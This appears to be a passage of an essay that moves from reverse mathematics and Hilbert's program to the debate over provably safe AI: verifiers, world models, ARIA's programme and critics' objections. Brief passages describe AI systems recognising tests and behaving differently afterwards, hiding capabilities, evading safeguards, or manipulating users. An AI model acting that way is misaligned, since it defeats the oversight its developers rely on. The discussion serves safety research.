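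The statement that program k halts has one quantifier, since it means "there is a number of steps after which k stops". The same argument works for formulas with two quantifiers, using programs that can consult the set just obtained. Repeating it again covers three quantifiers, and continuing this way gives every set that ACA0 provides.

In 1949, Ernst Specker constructed a computable sequence with no computable limit, and Friedman later turned this kind of example into a reversal. Such an example also shows that RCA0 alone does not prove the theorem. All the axioms of RCA0 hold if only computable sets exist, but c is not computable because no program can decide which programs halt.

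Eastaugh (2018), in *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis*, shows how a reversal can sharpen a philosophical disagreement. A mathematician who follows Weyl accepts the sets that ACA0 provides but rejects the axiom of Π¹₁-CA0 as circular. A colleague points out that the theorem about abelian groups implies this axiom, so the follower of Weyl has to give up either an ordinary theorem of algebra or the restriction on sets. Eastaugh does not regard this as a refutation, because someone who adopts a restrictive view presumably expects to lose some mathematics. But both people accept RCA0, where the reversal takes place, so they can agree that keeping the restriction means giving up the theorem.

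Even this agreement depends on an assumption from outside ACA0. Logicians typically show that ACA0 does not prove the stronger axiom by constructing a model of ACA0 in which the axiom fails. The construction proves that ACA0 is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot be carried out within ACA0.

### Conservation and Simpson's partial realization

A *conservation result* is a theorem that every statement of a given kind provable in a stronger theory is also provable in a weaker one. The conservation result that matters most for Hilbert's program, which logicians usually credit to Friedman, is that PRA proves every Π2 statement that WKL0 proves. A *Π2 statement* has the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a check that a computer can perform", as does "this program halts on every input".

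The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from three theorems. Leo Harrington proved that every theorem of WKL0 that is about numbers alone is also a theorem of RCA0. Friedman proved that RCA0 has the same theorems about numbers as a version of PA that restricts induction to properties of the form "some number passes this check". Charles Parsons proved that every Π2 theorem of this restricted PA is also a theorem of PRA.

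Harrington's proof shows how an axiom can provide new sets without making any new statements about numbers provable. If RCA0 does not prove some statement about numbers, the statement is false in some countable model of RCA0. Harrington showed how to add paths for all the infinite trees in such a model without changing its numbers. The result is a model of WKL0 in which the statement is still false, so WKL0 does not prove it either.

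Every Π1 statement is also a Π2 statement, so the result covers safety theorems. Suppose an engineer proves that a program never breaks its rule, and the proof uses the Heine–Borel theorem and the existence of solutions to certain differential equations. Both can be proved in WKL0. The same safety theorem then has a proof in PRA that doesn't mention real numbers or infinite trees. In 1985 Sieg described a primitive recursive procedure that constructs the PRA proof from the original one. The PRA proof can be enormously longer, which is a good reason to use the infinite objects as a shortcut.

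A conservation result gives the engineer more than a relative consistency proof would. A safety proof that uses set theory is reliable if set theory is consistent, and a relative consistency proof could at best replace this condition with the consistency of a weaker theory. But if a conservation result applies, the weaker theory proves the safety theorem itself.

Simpson based *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* on this result. He accepted that Gödel had ended the full program. But Hilbert had also hoped to show that any finitary statement provable by infinitary methods can be proved by finitary methods too, and this holds for the mathematics available in WKL0. That mathematics includes Brouwer's fixed point theorem, Gödel's completeness theorem for logic and Giuseppe Peano's existence theorem for ordinary differential equations.

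According to Zach (2007), *Hilbert's program then and now*, Hilbert wanted a satisfactory grounding for all of classical analysis and set theory, but WKL0 doesn't even prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. Adding that theorem would make the system no longer conservative over PRA for Π2 statements, because RCA0 plus the theorem gives ACA0. ACA0 proves every theorem of PA, including the consistency of PRA, a Π1 statement that PRA does not prove. Ramsey's theorem for pairs, however, can be added. In 2018 Ludovic Patey and Keita Yokoyama proved that WKL0 together with this theorem still has no Π2 theorems that PRA lacks.

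Simpson claimed only a partial realization, so the missing theorems limit the result without refuting it. John Burgess raised a more serious difficulty in 2010. Hilbert wanted to convince people who accept only finitary reasoning. Such people can follow Sieg's procedure as a way of turning one string of symbols into another, but to rely on every proof it produces, they must accept that everything PRA proves is true. This implies that PRA is consistent, which they cannot prove if finitary reasoning goes no further than PRA.

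Burgess's objection rules out a general justification for using WKL0, but it doesn't undermine any particular theorem. A finitist who doubts the engineer's safety proof can run the procedure to get a proof in PRA, then check it line by line. In practice, the length of that proof may be the bigger obstacle.

### Which reasoning counts as finitary

Simpson's argument also assumes that PRA contains all and only finitary reasoning. Georg Kreisel pointed out in a 1958 abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, that proving mathematically that Hilbert's plan fails requires a definition of "finitist". William Tait proposed one in 1981, under which the finitary functions are the primitive recursive ones and the finitary theorems are the Π1 statements that PRA proves. Kreisel set the limit of finitary reasoning much higher, at PA.

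They disagreed mainly about functions such as the following one, a simplified version of a function that Ackermann discovered in 1928:

π(0, x) = x + 1

π(i + 1, 0) = π(i, 1)

π(i + 1, x + 1) = π(i, π(i + 1, x))

These equations give π(1, x) = x + 2, π(2, x) = 2x + 3 and π(3, x) = 2^(x+3) − 3, while π(4, x) is a tower of exponents whose height grows with x. For each fixed i, π(i, x) is a primitive recursive function of x. But π(x, x) eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function, so no program can calculate it if the limit on every loop is set before the loop starts.

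In principle, anyone can calculate a particular value by applying the equations to written signs, which seems as finitary as anything in Hilbert's papers. But to see that the calculation always ends, one has to reason about i and x together, because each value depends on others with a lower i, or with the same i and a lower x, much as in the game with two counters.

Kreisel cited Hilbert's 1926 discussion of Ackermann's function as evidence that Hilbert considered the function finitary, but Tait thought Kreisel had misread the passage. Richard Zach concluded in 1998 that Hilbert did not go beyond primitive recursion in the early 1920s, but that there are reasons to think Hilbert, and especially Paul Bernays, later did. Tait's account is now broadly accepted, although some critics consider even PRA too generous.

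If Kreisel was right, Simpson's program could extend to ACA0. Friedman proved that ACA0 has exactly the same theorems about numbers as PA, so the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and everything else provable in ACA0 would also be safe to use as shortcuts. If PRA already goes beyond finitary reasoning, Simpson's result secures less than it seems to. The conservation theorems hold either way. They identify exactly which theory a person has to accept, and the dispute is about whether Hilbert would have called that theory finitary.

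### Goodstein's theorem

Some simple programs always halt, but even PA cannot prove that they do. Reuben Goodstein published the best-known example in 1944. The program takes a whole number and writes it in base 2, including the exponents, so that 4 becomes 2². It then replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3, this is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next two values are 60 and 83, and the program continues until it reaches 0.

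From 3, the program produces 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and halts. From 4, it also halts, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

Goodstein's theorem is that the program halts from every starting number. To prove it, we replace the base with ω at each stage, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base from 3 to 4 makes the number larger but leaves the ordinal the same, because ω replaces both bases. Subtracting 1 always lowers the ordinal. All these ordinals lie below ε0. Gentzen essentially assumed that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε0 can descend forever, and if that is true, the program must reach 0.

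In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this theorem. PA proves that the program halts from any particular number, but not that it halts from every number. The reason is a reversal in which RCA0 together with Goodstein's theorem proves that PA is consistent. ACA0 cannot prove the theorem either, because it proves nothing about numbers that PA does not, but ATR0 can.

Goodstein's theorem is a liveness claim, like the claim that a program eventually halts. A proof of such a claim is of little use if the wait is too long. When WKL0 proves a claim of this kind, so does PRA, and the PRA proof gives a primitive recursive bound on the number of steps, though that bound may still be extremely large. Someone who needs an answer in time can put a deadline in the specification. "The program halts within a million steps on every input" is a Π1 statement, because a computer can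 check any given input by running the program for a million steps.

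## The case for proving whole AI systems safe

Some AI researchers want to prove what an AI system will do in the world, not just facts about a program, such as that it halts within a million steps. They want these proofs to hold even if the system is much cleverer than the people relying on it. Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest version of this case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that mathematical proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work.

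### Limits on a smarter adversary

AI companies mostly try to make a model safe by training it to behave well. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this useful but inadequate. Training may make bad behaviour rare, but an attacker can search for prompts that still produce it, and anyone can alter an openly released model. They therefore assume that some AGI will be hostile or work for someone who is, and look for limits it could not get past. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

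The proposal relies on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Finding a proof can mean searching through an enormous number of strings of symbols, but checking it is quick. One checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is only about 300 lines of Python. People would write the checker and, perhaps with AI help, the specification. An untrusted AI could then write the program and the proof. If the proof were invalid, a sound checker would reject it, so nobody would have to understand the AI or follow its reasoning.

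Software that comes with such a proof is called *proof-carrying code*, an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro want to combine it with *provably compliant hardware*, which would run only such code. They also want other devices to enforce *provable contracts*, which are formal rules that secure hardware checks before allowing an action. The payment controller does this on a small scale, regardless of the agent's goals.

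One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the chips would not run an AI program without a safety certificate, the DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off. They compare this to drug regulation, in which a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically.

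All this requires technology that does not yet exist. Most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, so other AI systems would have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can handle. The hardware would have to detect tampering, ideally with a proof that it detects every physically possible attack. No one knows how to write "don't harm humans" as a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easier properties, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, or that an AI chip stops working unless a regulator keeps sending it cryptographic tokens.

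### Why proof might be the only way

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough to ensure safety. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems and shows that a set of axioms proves every statement that is true in all its models. From this and the fact that real computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may well find that way.

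The payment controller on the 8-bit chip illustrates this argument. Without a limit on the agent's requests, there is no proof that the agent stays within its allowance, and a request for 200 does take it over. Ordinary use might never include such a request, but an adversary would look for one.

But the completeness theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find a proof that exists. The only proof might be a list of every reachable state, which is far too long for a real computer. People may therefore fail to find a proof for a safe system. They may also fail because a gap in the axioms allows a situation that cannot occur in the real world.

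Tegmark and Omohundro have another, more convincing argument, which works even if the unproved system happens to be safe. Without a proof, people would have to decide whether to rely on the system by looking at evidence, and a hostile AGI could fabricate evidence or manipulate what people believe. It could not fabricate a valid proof of a false theorem, provided that the checker is sound and the axioms are true.

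### The three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework accepts bounds on the probability of harm as well as outright proofs. It also allows the AI to remain a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as a verifier approves the AI or its outputs.

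Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could show, for example, that a car's controller never turns the wheel beyond a certain angle. To show that the car does not injure anyone, the verifier also needs a description of how steering moves the car and where people might be.

An appendix gives a formal definition. A *policy* π is the rule the AI uses to choose its next action based on its past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. A specification φ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system avoids harm. The verifier calculates or estimates φ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues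 think society should ideally choose the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some things, particularly people, are too hard to predict. The modeller can instead describe everything that a pedestrian might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in that set. The payment proof similarly covers every request the agent might make.

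Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
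| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

A single system can mix levels. For example, engineers might have an excellent model of a car's sensors and a much rougher one of other drivers. If a world model has to come from machine learning, the paper suggests keeping many candidate theories and weighting them by how well they fit the data, because a single learned model may make wrong predictions with high confidence in a new situation. Level 4, which the paper calls very ambitious, requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

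Specifications become harder to write as a system's job becomes more open-ended. A measurable stand-in for "harm" may match human judgement in ordinary situations but differ from it when a capable system optimises for the stand-in. One remedy is a deliberately strict specification, which rules out some harmless behaviour to exclude everything harmful. AI systems could also help people compare two draft specifications by finding cases where the drafts give different results.

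For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier searches for failures and can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be zero if there is a full proof. They hope to automate this work with an AI trained only on mathematics and computer science. This AI would know little about the outside world, so they expect it to have less opportunity to seek power there.

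### A self-driving car, from model to certificate

The paper's fullest example is a self-driving car. The world model is a set of driving scenarios, with formal models of the car's other parts, the road users around it, the weather and so on. The specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, so avoiding a pedestrian could outrank staying in lane. Monitors check during the drive that the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over, which must satisfy a smaller core specification under weaker assumptions.

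A single rule shows what a certificate for this car could contain, although Dalrymple and colleagues do not work one out. Suppose a neural network is driving the car towards a stationary obstacle. Every tenth of a second, the network proposes an action, and a small controller either allows it or applies the brakes. In the world model, the car speeds up by at most 2 m/s each second, the brakes always slow it by at least 6 m/s each second, and the distance sensor is accurate. The specification is that the car never hits the obstacle.

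At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs at most v²/12 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, the invariant is

v²/12 ≤ d

or in words: the car can still stop in time. The controller preserves this by allowing an action only if

d ≥ 0.1v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)²/12

The first two terms on the right are the furthest the car can travel in a tenth of a second, and the last is the distance it might then need to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the first two add up to about 2 metres and the last is about 34 metres, so the controller brakes if the obstacle is less than about 36 metres away. Braking also preserves the invariant, because the stopping distance shrinks by at least as much as the car moves forward. If the invariant holds at the start, then by induction the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the network outputs. The certificate would be a machine-checkable version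 of this argument.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 3 m/s each second. The controller lets the network speed up the car at 36 metres and then brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The framework's monitors are meant to catch such failures, but they must do so early enough for the backup system to stop the car.

A restricted domain makes the assumptions easier to defend. Engineers already build formal world models for aircraft controllers, whose operating conditions they know or can control. The company could likewise certify its car only for dry roads. It could also approve a system for a limited period and require a new verification before extending the approval, so each verification would only have to cover one period.

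The framework can also take account of doubts about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a policy that is proved safe in the model for n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If we treat each journey as a step and the braking assumption fails on at most one journey in 10,000, the probability that the car gets through 1,000 journeys without a violation is at least 90%. If the assumption fails on at most one journey in 1,000, the bound falls to 37%. The formula requires ε to be a limit on the risk at each step, given that the model has been right so far. Estimating ε requires measuring brakes on real roads, so even a car with a perfect proof needs testing.

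### What the guarantee is relative to

Every guarantee in the framework is therefore conditional. The definition requires the verifier to show that the AI satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model", and even a failure probability of zero is relative to that model. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in stating this condition openly. They argue that any approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit, so a regulator or a member of the public can challenge a particular assumption. Rivals who do not trust each other could also check the same certificate, much as countries verify each other's compliance with nuclear treaties.

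This is a good argument, and it resembles the best defence of Gentzen's consistency proof. But a world model will contain many more assumptions than Gentzen's proof, and most of them will be about matters that mathematics cannot settle.

In places, Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that we can be confident that a system *truly* satisfies its specification if we verify it relative to our best theories of physics and the specification keeps it within the conditions where those theories are accurate. But nobody can work out the state of a particular chip or car from physics alone. They also argue that an AI needs to plan very reliably to threaten humanity, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas the guarantee has to cover every plan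 the AI might choose. Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for that.

Dalrymple and colleagues, in their later paper, are more cautious about claiming that proof is the only way than Tegmark and Omohundro were in 2023. They argue in their abstract that the approach is necessary, but in their conclusion they recommend a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability research (which studies how a model works internally). They also expect partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote off switches, to be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail.

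### Why they don't rely on testing

Unlike the guarantee, testing a system in the real world does not depend on a model of that world. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing finds real faults, but they do not think it can provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they reason, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. The estimate also holds only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

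Testing is even less reliable when somebody is trying to make the system fail. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT, where users found ways around the safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months. The system itself might also be the adversary. If it can recognise a test, it can behave well during it and differently afterwards, and further tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

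The case for relying on models draws partly on older kinds of engineering. Reportedly, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This supports using models in general more than it supports formal proof, since bridge engineers mostly relied on calculations, tested materials and generous safety margins.

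Recent assessments of AI companies' own models support the complaint about testing. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected is very unlikely. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) But the report warns that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

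METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

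Two weeks later METR published a review of another section, for which it had seen much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by July.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is worrying for people who want provable safety. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that reason will disappear as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that current methods cannot rule out misalignment in a more capable model, but no evidence that anyone could prove such a model safe, which is the harder part of the case to support.

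### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded an attempt to make the framework practical. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million and aims to produce safety standards for transformational AI. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's thesis, describes the original plan. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The plan included a common language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA also funded six teams to study how such tools could reflect society's values and fit into its institutions. Another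 part of the programme, budgeted at £18 million, was meant to train AI models to do the work.

ARIA cancelled that last part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that after the last four or five frontier models, many of the capabilities a dedicated team would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Nora Ammann, another of the 2024 paper's 17 authors, later took over from Dalrymple.

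Another reason for the change of direction, according to Ammann, is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

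These changes support Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 prediction that AI would soon automate much of the work of writing and proving programs. ARIA was confident enough of this to stop paying for it. The changes weaken their proposal for a global standard under which powerful hardware won't run unproved code. Without broad agreement, an attacker can use hardware that doesn't check for proofs.

The tools are still being built. In May 2026 Ammann presented the modelling language as one of the programme's goals, along with a database where many AI agents could store and check proofs at once. For a system like a power grid, people may not be able to write down an invariant as simple as the car's v²/12 ≤ d, so the programme aims to have AI learn a function that plays the same role. A small trusted checker could then verify that function.

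Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the trusted base will increasingly consist of specifications and the assumptions around them. People will have to audit these carefully, so part of the programme is developing ways to show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A regulator who receives a valid proof from a company will also need good reason to believe that the proof covers the system the company is running.

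## The case that proofs will not reach the threats that matter

Even if a regulator confirms that a proof covers the system a company is running, the proof may not cover the danger. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that, at least in the near term, formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the worst threats from AI, such as engineered pathogens, mass misinformation and loss of control over AI. Dickson still values formal verification as engineers use it now and expects it to help make cars and drones safer. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes a similar argument. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, also wants formal verification to be among the methods used.

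Dickson argues that if proofs of physical safety were practical, we should expect to see some already, because they would be worth a lot of money. Yet DNA synthesis machines don't come with proofs that they cannot make smallpox, and drones don't come with proofs that they cannot crash. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* offered ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as a counterexample. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the US aviation regulator has since deployed the system. But the proof is partial and conditional. Another commenter pointed out that it covers only part of the problem and assumes that aircraft respond correctly to the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults.

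Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Guaranteed safe AI largely avoids this problem, because the verifier can check the AI's outputs instead. The verifier then depends on the world model, and most of the sceptics' arguments are about that model.

### A verified lander can still crash

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. This guaranteed nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk of failure to software. On these figures, perfect software would have cut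 the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

The comparison is fair for systems whose main dangers are physical. It is less useful for cyberattacks, because no one was trying to break into the lander. If an adversary can reach a system only through its software, removing the software's flaws removes much more than a fifth of the risk. But most of Dickson's examples involve harm outside the computer.

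Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, which a physical system matches only approximately. Developers of self-driving cars have spent heavily on safety and do verify properties of the onboard models, but they don't sell cars with a proof that the cars won't crash. Dickson expects at best guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". Hatfield-Dodds thinks the world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

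Omohundro answered Dickson with the example of bridges. About five million exist, and some have stood for centuries. Engineers design them using equations, tables of material properties and rules whose limits they know, and he argued that these methods are much better than a rough approximation over a short period. A proof assistant could check that a bridge designed by an AI follows the same rules, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

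Another commenter replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still falls down. The payment controller on the 8-bit chip had the same weakness. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries and said that such adversaries call for a much higher standard. The bridge example therefore answers part of Dickson's objection, because it shows that models can stay accurate for a long time, but it isn't evidence that they stay accurate under attack. The argument that only proof is good enough assumes there will be an attacker.

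Omohundro's own example of a failed model comes from computer memory. Programmers assume that a memory cell keeps its contents until something writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof about the program's 0s and 1s would not have ruled this out, even though chip design is about as close to purely symbolic as engineering gets. Omohundro proposes modelling the electrical behaviour too and proving that programs never produce the dangerous patterns. That could work, but the new proof would rely on the electrical model, and an adversary could look for flaws in that model too.

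The discussion also covered the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, and the calculation is impossible at the level of basic physics. Omohundro answered that "in general, we can't prevent physical failures", but that engineers can bound their probability and limit the damage. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim, because Tegmark (2023) wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics" in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the proposal.

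Supporters of guaranteed safe AI say that critics offer a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof that the chance of failure is below some limit is still a guarantee. Dickson replies that for the threats that matter, the limit would have to be extremely low. If a DNA synthesis machine wrongly accepts a dangerous request 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of success. Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need nearly as detailed a model as one with almost 100%. This is plausible when nobody understands how the harm would come about, but less so for generators and brakes, whose failure rates engineers can measure.

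### The DNA synthesis machine

Dickson argues that nobody could produce the proof of safety that Tegmark and Omohundro demanded of DNA synthesis machines in their 2023 paper. A DNA sequence might be harmful because it encodes a virus, for example, or because somebody inserts it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Dickson thinks that even for viruses alone, predicting precisely what a new one does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single "minimal" cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and most are far more complex.

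The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about one millionth of the whole. The map took years and filled 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand. At the same level of detail, a map of a whole brain would fill about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds described the DNA proposal as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

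These figures rule out an exact simulation, but a safety proof may not need one. It needs a model that is a *sound over-approximation*, which means the model allows everything that can really happen and may also allow things that never happen. For example, a model that only requires a temperature to stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the real temperature is 20 or 49.

Omohundro illustrated this with a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and the spring has stiffness k, the equation of motion is

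m·d²x/dt² = −kx

where x is the distance from the resting position. One could simulate the motion moment by moment from an exact starting point. But it follows from the equation that the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where v is the speed. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). The energy is an invariant, like the total in the payment controller, and it limits the motion for all time. The proof doesn't need the exact starting position or speed, only an upper limit on the starting energy.

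This is a good answer to the claim that proofs need complete initial data. It helps with the worst threats only if a similar quantity can be found for a human body or a society, and a commenter thought it highly unlikely that one exists for complex neural networks. Omohundro accepted that nobody can predict such systems in detail and proposed proving that they stay within set limits instead. Omohundro also argued that physicists already know all the basic laws that govern everyday life. A commenter who agreed about the physics still thought this didn't help much, because engineers have to reason with approximations and can't tell from the known laws which ones are safe.

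Supporters have suggested an over-approximation for viruses. One could check every protein that the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus would not infect people. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It needs vastly less computation than Dickson's simulation of a whole body, but it is narrower and doesn't cover the CRISPR case. Somebody would also still have to show that the model of each pair of proteins never misses a real interaction. Its supporters admit that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

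They also cite a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but a rough substitute with three extra springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has proved a limit on the substitute's error, and a missed ball harms no one, so the robot shows that simple models can be useful but is little evidence about guarantees.

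Omohundro's main reply is to limit the proof to the machine's electronics and software and leave biology out of it. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would reject any sequence without a valid signature. This goal is much more realistic, and one commenter complained that Dickson had ignored it, since the proposals already included machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. But the 2023 paper also called for designs that were "provably safe for humans", and a signature proves only that the board approved the sequence. The board's judgement therefore becomes part of the trusted base, and if the board signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will accept it.

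Dickson also points out that, even for this modest version, a buyer can check a proof about a machine without knowing whether it describes the machine they have. The machine's circuits might contain a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. The user of an AI system on a distant server can't inspect the hardware at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection, to which AI companies are unlikely to agree. Supporters propose to link each proof to its device cryptographically and to build hardware that deletes its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. They acknowledge that people would then have to trust the hardware. The proof would still be useful, but a sceptic would need more than a small program to check it.

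### Harm to people

For threats such as misinformation, even writing the specification can be hard. A chatbot cannot predict whether someone will read its answer privately, post it online or put it in a political speech, so Dickson doubts that a modeller could even decide whose minds to include in the model. A true statement or genuine photograph can also mislead people when taken out of context, so a rule against false statements would miss some misinformation. Banning misleading statements as well would require a theory of how people form beliefs.

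The difficulty also arises with harm to other software. A commenter who favours proof-carrying code distinguished proving that a program is secure from proving that it is harmless. A proof of security is about how the program responds to its inputs. To prove that the program never damages anything else, one has to describe everything it might affect. The commenter imagined an old database server on the internet with an unknown bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. No one can write a rule against that series of requests, because no one knows that it is dangerous.

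Omohundro would prove the database secure instead, and described the aim as securing infrastructure against attacks by AI. This works for software that people can replace. But an AI can also do harm by persuading or deceiving people, who cannot be redesigned. A critic asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

One answer is to leave the AI almost no way to influence its users. It would only submit solutions to formal problems, and it would have to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. It could then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, so it could convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. This meets the objection only for a narrow class of tasks, because most useful work, such as writing a report or designing a building, has many acceptable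 results. The same critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. Where uniqueness is too strict, supporters would accept a limit on how much the AI can convey through its choice of solution, but every extra bit gives it more room to manipulate.

They also point out that a safety specification need not define harm in general. For a power grid, it could list the voltages and loads that the controller must avoid. Supporters now say openly that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots or anything that depends on what particular people do. In saying so, they concede Dickson's point about misinformation. This is also relevant to other sceptics' complaint that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether the method is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when asked why it is necessary.

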